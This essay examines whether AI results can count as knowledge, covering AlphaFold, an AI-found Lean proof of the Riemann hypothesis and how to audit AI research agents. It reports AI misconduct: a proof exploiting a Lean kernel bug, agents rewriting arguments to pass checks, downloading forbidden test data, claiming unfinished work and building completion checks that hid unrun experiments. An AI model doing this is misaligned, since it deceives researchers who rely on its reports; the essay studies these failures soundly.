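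Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes how many scientists work, but objects that it does not distinguish trust from reliance or address who is responsible. This is a fair criticism of a theory of scientific collaboration, but Durán and Formanek were asking when a belief is justified. Ortmann proposes making trustworthy evaluators part of the account, which adds the people it had left out.

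A harder objection, which Duede raises, is that past success may not carry over to new cases. If the 1,000 test images all came from adult rats, the team has little evidence of how well the network works on newborn rats, whose liver tissue looks different. The team could test the network again on newborn rats if pathologists can classify those images. But scientists also want to use AI where nobody knows the answers, so they cannot validate the results directly. Expert judgement may not help much either, because experts are least able to spot mistakes in areas they know little about.

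Scientists can often use theory to judge how far to extend a simulation's result, but they usually have no such guide for a trained network. Computational reliabilism can therefore justify relying on a network for cases like those it was tested on. For a new case, scientists also need a reason to think it is like the tested cases in the ways that matter.

Philosophers disagree about how much opacity matters when a system has a good record. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that we can appropriately trust AI systems nobody can explain if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. But *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. Both could be partly right, since a record that justifies choosing a compound for a laboratory test might not justify giving a patient a dangerous drug.

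### The AlphaFold trilemma

AlphaFold is a good test of these ideas because scientists use its predictions widely. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Working out the shape in a laboratory, with methods such as X-ray crystallography, is slow and expensive. The main public archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, and by 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. That year Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, which built the system, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

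Zakharova (2024), in the preprint *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, says that most scientists take the predicted structures at face value. In drug discovery, for example, researchers may design molecules to fit a predicted structure and test them in the laboratory without testing the structure itself. If a molecule works, that is some evidence that the relevant part of the structure was about right, but most of the 200 million predictions have not had even this indirect test.

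She doubts that computational reliabilism can explain why such predictions would be knowledge. Nobody has measured the new structures, and there is no general theory of protein folding to compare them with. She may be underestimating the evidence. In the CASP competitions, researchers predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet made public, and AlphaFold did extremely well. Scientists therefore have good evidence that it can predict some structures it has not seen. They have less evidence about proteins that are hard to study in the laboratory, which may differ from those in the competitions.

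Zakharova presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of accessing it.

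Each claim has something in its favour. Scientists treat AlphaFold's predictions as an authoritative source, much as they treat measured structures. But astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of how comets move. Someone who merely had a good record of guessing future Nobel-winning discoveries would not seem to know what those discoveries will be. And if a black box fell from the sky and nobody could open it, it would be strange to call its contents scientific knowledge.

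The conflict arises because no human knows a general principle of protein folding from which AlphaFold's predictions follow. If the predictions are knowledge and must rest on a known principle, AlphaFold must have acquired that principle in training. But nobody can extract it from the network. Zakharova accepts both that the predictions are knowledge and that they must rest on a known principle, so she concludes that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque to scientists.

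To make sense of this, Zakharova uses Alexander Bird's account, in which scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and not to individual minds. For Bird, such knowledge must take the form of propositions, be backed by mechanisms that help ensure its truth, and be available for use in further research or social decisions. A result in a library book can be scientific knowledge even if nobody currently remembers it. Zakharova goes further than Bird's examples and argues that human access is not essential, provided that something plays the right part in the larger system.

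In *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, Song also attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with the research community and other scientific products, but denies that it comes from its predictions matching what they describe. This denial seems to go too far. Checks by other scientists can show that AlphaFold is reliable, but a predicted structure is accurate only if the protein has roughly that shape.

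A critic can accept that AlphaFold is extremely useful and still resist Zakharova's conclusion by treating its predictions as well-supported hypotheses rather than knowledge. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, whom Zakharova cites, take this position and say that the predictions do not replace experiments. Zakharova replies that calling the predictions less than knowledge makes no practical difference, since scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way. But the difference would matter if a prediction conflicted with a careful measurement, because scientists would normally look for an error in the prediction before they doubted the measurement.

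Zakharova's own examples also partly support the critic. She notes that astronomers predicted Neptune before they observed it, and that physicists accepted black holes long before they had direct evidence. These cases show only that an unconfirmed prediction can be knowledge when a well-tested theory supports it, and AlphaFold's predictions have no such theory behind them.

Another option is to reject the demand for a known principle. Zakharova considers a weaker rule, under which a prediction can also count as knowledge if it comes from enough suitable data through appropriate methods for filtering out errors. She objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, and she compares relying on its success rate to believing that your lottery ticket will lose because nearly all tickets do. You are almost certainly right, but you don't know it will. The comparison is not very close, because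 your belief about the ticket would be the same whichever number won, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the protein's amino acid sequence. The weaker rule therefore seems defensible, and anyone who accepts it can call the predictions knowledge without saying anything about a hidden principle.

The critic can also deny that AlphaFold has acquired a principle of folding. It might rely on similarities between related proteins that reveal little about how a chain folds. Zakharova acknowledges that such shortcuts are possible but assumes, for the sake of argument, that the system embodies a principle. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) offer some support for that assumption in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* They adapt the well-known argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true, arguing that AlphaFold2's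 success likewise suggests that it accurately represents important aspects of proteins. But a system could represent the finished shapes accurately without representing the process that produces them.

Even if AlphaFold contains a principle, that principle does not obviously meet Bird's conditions. Other scientists can review, cite and correct a predicted structure, but not a principle that nobody can state. Zakharova sees little difference between the two, because the hidden principle influences research through the predictions. But the difference matters a great deal to someone who has to vouch for a finding. A researcher who publishes a predicted structure can explain how others tested AlphaFold and why she thinks her protein resembles the ones they used, but she cannot say which principle of folding gives the protein that shape.

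## Accepting a computer-checked proof that no one has read

Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem were trusting a computer program. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a new version of the proof that the proof assistant Coq could check down to its kernel, the small core program that does the final checking. This reduced what mathematicians had to trust, because they no longer relied on software written for that one problem.

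In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text, which mathematicians could read, and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the journal's referees reportedly said they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues finished a formal, computer-checked proof in 2014. In November 2026 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a formal proof that came with no readable argument.

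### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros at the negative even numbers are well understood. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study questions such as how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts.

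Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 files containing 17,374,215 lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The note does not contain the proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous, unreadable document.

That document is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note wrongly gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, and some accounts repeated that figure, which Landymore reports Alpöge called a joke the following Monday. Alpöge also said he expected most of the material to prove unnecessary. He seems to have been right, because a rewrite that proves the same theorems in 112,827 lines appeared on 25 November.

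Mathematicians did not wait for the shorter version. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. No journal had taken part, and nobody had read the whole argument.

The certificate was organised around four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted on his Xena blog eight days before the release. He asked whether the formal statement means what people think it means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

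### Does the statement mean the right thing?

People have to judge the formal statement for themselves. Buzzard shows a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement in the code is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a Lean statement unprovable would be easy to discover, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof would pass the check and everyone might accept it. Some papers' Lean code doesn't state the main theorem at all. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release.

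The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere.

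The definition fits on one line, although a reader must also check how Mathlib defines the zeta function. The definition predates Alpöge's proof, so it could not have been written to suit the proof.

Other famous theorems are harder to state. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard estimates that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. AI wrote the library that contains these definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right.

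The completed proof is itself evidence that the code defines the groups correctly. If one definition were wrong, the list would probably omit a real group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a list with extra entries could still include every group it should.

### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

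People and AI systems write Lean proofs in a compressed form. When Lean compiles a proof, it fills in the details and produces a fully explicit derivation for the kernel to check. The part that fills in the details does not have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any bad step.

Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

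Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the code for the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file. One of them, the MIT number theorist Andrew Sutherland, published the results and log files of his checks as he went. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release.

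Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing. An archive this large might define its own version of the zeta function under a familiar name and prove something easy about that. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a "challenge" file that contained the statement without a proof and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of a proof checker called con-leche, compared the challenge with the theorem proved in Alpöge's code, and both found that the statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

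He also checked the axioms and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard ones. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof to fill in later, but Lean lists the gap as an extra axiom, so this check also showed that Alpöge had left none.

J. L. Nielsen argued, in a manuscript dated the day of the release, that the proof was invalid because some of the conditions defined inside it were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection in an audit of the archive. A trivially true condition would be a serious problem in the statement of the theorem, which might then establish almost nothing, but it does not invalidate a proof that uses it, because anything that follows validly from a trivial fact is still true. At worst, Alpöge's archive contains steps that contribute nothing.

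### Could the proof exploit a bug?

Buzzard's last question had become urgent over the summer. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, you will always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one. Kumar's file passed Lean's official kernel, but it was not a valid proof.

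De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression there. Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

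Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running a second checker written by someone else. Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug that Bailey's project had since fixed. The incident shows that a second checker adds protection, because a false proof needs a different bug to get past each one. It also shows that two such bugs can be found, particularly by an AI system that is good at finding them.

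Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real solution was a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and his experiments led to one called con-leche. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, but that he and others wanted to remove the possibility.

According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Breitner and Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. So if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a contradiction. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. A further proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler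 bug would now have to affect both versions.

On 20 November con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the exported Riemann proof, in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda also accepted them, in nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five files but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. Sutherland published these difficulties along with the successes. Lean's official kernel was still checking the export when he last updated the page that day, but had accepted it by the time of the certificate.

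Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reran the main checks from Alpöge's original archive. On 21 November he reported no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) and published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude to run their checks. If these were the only checks, a sceptic would have good reason to object. But Claude did not write Bailey's checker or Lean's official kernel, so a mistake it made in all its roles would still have had to get past them. The official kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and dozens of people obtained the same exported file.

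### What people still have to trust

The checks still require some trust. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists the assumptions behind Comparator, which include a correct kernel and a working sandbox (a protected area that keeps unknown code from interfering with the rest of the computer). Users also have to trust the operating system and the hardware. A faulty processor could in principle report success when it should not, so it is useful that *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) reproduced the checks on AArch64 processors, whose design differs from that of ordinary Intel and AMD chips.

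| What has to be right | Who vouches for it | How someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis | Loeffler and Stoll, and the experts who vetted it for Mathlib | Read the definition and the definitions it uses |
| The match between that statement and what Alpöge's code proves | The authors of the two comparison tools and the people who ran them | Run either tool on the published files |
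| The proof checkers | Their authors, including Bailey, Breitner and de Moura | Run a different checker or write a new one |
| Lean's axioms and the consistency of set theory | Mathematicians generally, who have relied on set theory for about a century | Nobody can prove this without assuming something at least as strong |
| Compilers, operating systems and hardware | The makers, though none of them has promised anything about this proof | Repeat the checks on different equipment |
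| The reports that the checks succeeded | Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean and Mathlib communities | Compare the logs and files, or repeat the checks |

Suppose a number theorist has proved a result that depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis and wants to use the computer-checked proof to remove that assumption. She already trusts set theory and her computer. She must now also accept that Mathlib's definitions are right and that several checkers did not all fail on the same file. She could also run con-leche herself if she has a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Her grounds for accepting the theorem seem at least as good as for most published theorems, which she usually accepts because she trusts the author and the journal.

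An author normally vouches for an argument and can explain it to anyone who has doubts. Here, named people vouch for the statement and the checks, and can answer questions about both, but nobody yet vouches for the argument from their own understanding of it. Alpöge has been open about not having mastered the surrounding mathematics.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

The certificate applies to the code, and a written proof that accompanies the code may be a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of the result, and the argument in the paper differs from the one Lean checked, although a reader might reasonably assume they were the same.

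Their simplest example shows why that does not follow. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

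The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose solution depends on a given function F. Under this lemma, controlling the solution and its first m derivatives requires controlling F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires controlling F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

The Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's because it requires F to have one more derivative. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. The paper's proof needs a sum whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency. The Lean proof uses one whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power, and that faster decay requires the extra derivative.

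Another mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions with certain properties must be identical, the paper bounds the effect of their pressure difference near the edge of a large ball. Its bound depends on one measure of how much the two velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and it can't simply be converted into the paper's bound. The Lean proof splits the calculation differently and uses other inequalities.

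Bastounis and colleagues explain why an AI system might change an argument like this. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. That test does not reward following the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they argue that it still needs ordinary review. They also argue that the general problem of translating mathematical language faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with the code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. But such comparisons take a long time, and a paper of more than 100 pages has many lemmas.

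This matters to people who want to reuse part of a proof. If someone needs the paper's four-derivative estimate for a different problem, the certificate for the main theorem does not support it. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but it will return as people write explanations of his code, since each could differ from the argument that Lean checked.

### Errors in proofs that people can read

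The alternative to a machine check is usually a human referee, and referees miss a lot. When mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had completed the classification of finite simple groups, one large case was still open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages. The whole human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it.

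Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that its AI agents turned this proof into Lean code in 24 days and found further errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The theorem still held, which suggests that the experts had been right to believe it even though parts of the written proof were wrong. Mathematicians often know a subject well enough to sense whether a result is true, and they can usually repair small mistakes. They may not have that instinct to rely on when an AI-generated argument is in an area nobody knows well.

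A readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared on 20 November. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, and Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading it for months. Because of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported problems in it that they had found with the help of AI models.

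Treating these problems as typical of human work would be unfair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo described the draft as far from ready. Neither case gives an error rate, because nobody has counted how many steps in the classification were wrong and a draft is not a published paper. But both show that a readable proof is not necessarily correct. Masullo's proof was written in ordinary mathematical language, and an expert had spent months on it, but readers with AI tools still found problems within hours.

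Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer suggested that he write the proof in Lean, and did not look for a mistake. When Fukui did so with the help of AI agents, he found that he had never proved a claim that the whole argument depended on.

### What is a certificate worth?

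Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they disagree about what mathematicians have gained. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a particularly critical view. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, they asked in *After Math* (2026) whether AI might be about to "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess and Go. After Alpöge's release, they answered with *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

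De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, mathematicians had to grasp the main ideas behind a theorem to prove it, and could then pass those ideas on. A proof also gives a reader reasons that do not depend on anyone's word. In practice, mathematicians trust each other about areas they don't know, but each could in principle go back and check. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want a proof to do.

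The best reply uses the standard explanation, which they accept, that an informal proof can establish its conclusion because someone could in principle turn it into a complete formal one. If so, it would be odd to accept the informal proof but doubt the result when the formal version exists. Duede and Davey had also allowed that a formal proof could turn a neural network's result into mathematical knowledge. And a reader who works through 1,000 pages relies on her memory of the early chapters, much as Burge's mathematician relies on her memory of a lemma.

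This reply supports accepting the theorem, but it does not answer the complaint about ideas. Someone can run con-leche in four minutes and learn nothing about why the zeros lie where they do. Part of the disagreement is over the word "proof". If a proof must be intelligible, Alpöge's code may become one as people learn to read it, even if the code stays the same. De Toffoli and Duede might accept that consequence. It would be simpler to say that Alpöge has proved the theorem and that nobody yet has a good explanation of it.

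Fukui recalls an older, more practical objection. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people become confident in a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought nobody would do this with a long formal verification of a computer program, and concluded that such verifications could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics.

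Their argument raises three questions about the Riemann proof. The certificate depends on a specification, so someone has to make sure that the specification describes the right theorem. The certificate also depends on a checker, which seems to need another checker, and so on without end. Even if the specification and the checker are both correct, one can still ask what use mathematicians can make of a proof they can't read.

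The specification is a weakness for the classification of finite simple groups, because perhaps nobody has checked its definitions. It is a much smaller weakness for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and many experts have examined it. Mathematicians also do not have to verify an endless series of checkers. They can stop when several independent programs agree and one of them has been proved correct using set theory, which mathematicians rely on anyway. Errors are still possible, as they are when referees check a proof.

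A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but his guarantee that it always works depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That guarantee no longer needs an unproved assumption, and neither do other results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people have to do something with a proof before they accept it. But for the Riemann proof, people wrote the statement, ran the checks and argued about the results in public without reading the proof itself. Fukui thinks people will now use their judgement mainly before the proof, in choosing the formal statement, and after it, in understanding why the theorem is true.

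Terence Tao is mainly concerned with that later work. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), posted on the day of Alpöge's release, ranks three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". The first is a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids, which also has a Lean version. The second is a readable but incomplete account of a Navier–Stokes result. The last is the Riemann proof, which was available only in Lean. On a first look, Tao thought this proof drew on much of the Langlands program, a vast set of connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics.

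Tao had explained in September why digestion matters. He said the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct importance for applications, because engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their calculations work. Much of its value to mathematicians is in what they might learn by solving it. Tao (2026) feared that an AI solution could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

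One reply is that people can study a proof once it exists. Anyone who simplifies a formal proof can also check at once whether the new version still works. The shorter Riemann proof is about 1/150 the length of Alpöge's original, and it passed checks by six kernels within a day of its release. Mathematicians could spend years shortening it further without worrying that they had broken it.

So far, though, AI has done much of the work of explaining the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is a working draft that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. AI agents have also produced a section-by-section reading of the shorter version, but no human has refereed that reading. These texts may help a mathematician who works through them, but they are not evidence that anyone has understood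 the proof.

Mathematicians may need more incentive to do that work, since they have traditionally earned more credit for proving theorems than for explaining them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that someone who writes a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should get the kind of credit that people have received for proving an open problem.

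## Testing an AI-generated empirical finding

A proof checker can certify a theorem because the file contains everything the proof depends on. The biologist's finding depends on what happened in 2,000 tumours, and no program can confirm that from the agent's report. The finding could be wrong even if every line of the agent's code ran as intended.

The data may be wrong. Suppose the hospital recorded patients who stopped taking the drug because of side effects as patients whose tumours did not respond. The agent would then get the wrong answer even if it counted correctly.

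The agent might also have chosen its analysis after seeing the results. If it tested 5,000 genes that had nothing to do with the drug, using the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 250 would seem to predict resistance by chance. The gap in the biologist's data, 65 percent against 30 percent, is too large to have arisen that way. But the agent could have started with a much smaller gap and widened it by trying several definitions of "high" activity, or by leaving out tumours that did not fit.

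Interpretations can also go beyond the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave Kosmos, an AI research agent developed by Edison Scientific, chemical measurements from the brains of mice, some of which had entered a cold, protective state. Kosmos's figures matched those of the original researchers almost exactly. It then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, rather than making new ones. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data could not settle this, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making or using it.

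### Five checks, from cheapest to strongest

The easiest check is to rerun the agent's code on the same data, which might take an afternoon. If the count is again 156 of 240 tumours, the biologist knows that the agent did not make it up. The rerun can't show her whether the code or the data are right, because it repeats any mistake in them.

In a few days, a specialist could audit a random sample of the report's claims, tracing each one to the code, data or publication behind it. This can catch real numbers attributed to the wrong source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed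 figures. An audit would still miss faults in the hospital's records and anything the agent left out of its report.

In an independent reanalysis, another statistician gets the data and the question but not the agent's code. This could take weeks. If an equally reasonable definition of "high" activity shrinks the gap to 40 percent versus 35 percent, the finding depended on the agent's choice of definition. But the statistician would be using the same hospital records and would probably not notice any errors in them.

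Predicting unseen data is a stronger test because nobody can adjust the analysis to fit results that do not exist yet. The biologist could predict in writing that 65 percent of new patients with high activity in the gene will not respond to the drug, and then follow 40 of them. She should see about 26 non-responders if the agent is right, and about 14 if the gene makes no difference. Such predictions sometimes fail. The AI system described in *Closing the Empirical Loop* recorded its hypotheses before seeing new data from human participants, and in a study of visual memory, only two of its five hypotheses received even partial support.

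The data must be unseen, though. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoveryAgent* that their research agent had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. They also excluded Kosmos from one comparison because it had retrieved the answers from the internet. Collecting the data after the agent has finished avoids this problem. But even a successful prediction would not show that the gene causes resistance, and the records of new patients from the same hospital might have the same flaws.

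Laboratory replication is usually the slowest and most expensive check. The biologist could test the causal claim directly by switching the gene off in resistant tumour cells and seeing whether the drug starts to work. However, cells in a dish may behave differently from tumours in patients, and a success would not support the report's other claims.

### What can an audit of 30 claims show?

Suppose the agent's report makes 400 claims and a specialist checks 30 of them, drawn at random. If a share p of all the claims is wrong, the chance that all 30 are correct is about (1 − p)³⁰. When p is 10 percent, that chance is about 4 percent. So if the specialist finds no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 10 percent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so lowering it to 1 percent would require checking about 300 claims without finding an error.

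If the specialist finds three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval is roughly 2 to 27 percent. The full report could therefore contain anywhere from 8 to more than 100 wrong claims.

These figures assume that the specialist recognises every error in the sample. If the specialist would catch only half of them, a clean audit is compatible with an error rate of nearly 20 percent. This is a realistic worry. In a very small study, Queen and colleagues put deliberate errors into an AI-written paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four, who also had an AI auditing tool with access to complete records of the work, found an average of 3.5.

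Conclusions often depend on several claims, so they can be unreliable even when each claim has a low chance of being wrong. Suppose the agent recommends a different drug for patients in whom the gene is highly active. This might require that the laboratory measured the gene correctly, that the hospital recorded the responses correctly, that the link holds among patients of the same age and tumour stage, that the gene contributes to resistance, and that the other drug avoids this resistance. If each claim is 90 percent likely to be true and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

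Real claims may be related, so the probability that the recommendation is correct could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. If the claims are independent, each would have to be about 98 percent likely for the recommendation to be 90 percent likely. The biologist should therefore use a random sample of claims to estimate the report's overall error rate, but also check every claim that her next experiment depends on.

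### How accurate are AI research agents?

Mitchener and colleagues tested Kosmos in a similar way. They took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to check them with their own analyses or literature searches. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the publications it had cited. They supported 79.4 percent of the statements overall. They supported 85.5 percent of those based on data analysis and 82.1 percent of those based on the literature, but only 57.9 percent of those that combined or interpreted evidence.

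An average Kosmos report makes 75 to 100 claims, so at this rate 15 to 20 of them would be wrong. The figure for interpretation is the least certain. The percentages imply that the experts supported 11 of 19 interpretive statements, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 34 to 80 percent. Kosmos's developers ran this evaluation themselves, but they were frank about the system's weaknesses, including its tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

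Lee, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much stricter test in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for research directions that nobody had yet published. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not completed.

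One agent planned to test four methods at two settings, but its schedule included them at only one. It then built its completion check from that schedule, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke a single rule, so, as with the five claims, a high pass rate on each criterion can still leave many papers failing. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 97.8 percent of the integrity criteria, but only 11 of its 15 papers satisfied all of them. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, so the total of 114 failures depends partly on which model judged. The results also suggest rapid improvement. No paper by Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check, but four by its successor,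 Opus 5.5, did.

Agents also have trouble recognising when they should stop. In a blinded audit of 60 pieces of analytical work, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 percent of the points where they should not have proceeded, with a wide interval of 31 to 61 percent.

Some researchers think that counting correct answers is not enough, because AI agents can produce correct results without reasoning scientifically. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) cites a study in which this happened, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. The best agents scored close to perfect on some routine simulations. But in 68 percent of the records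 the researchers analysed, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and they revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26 percent.

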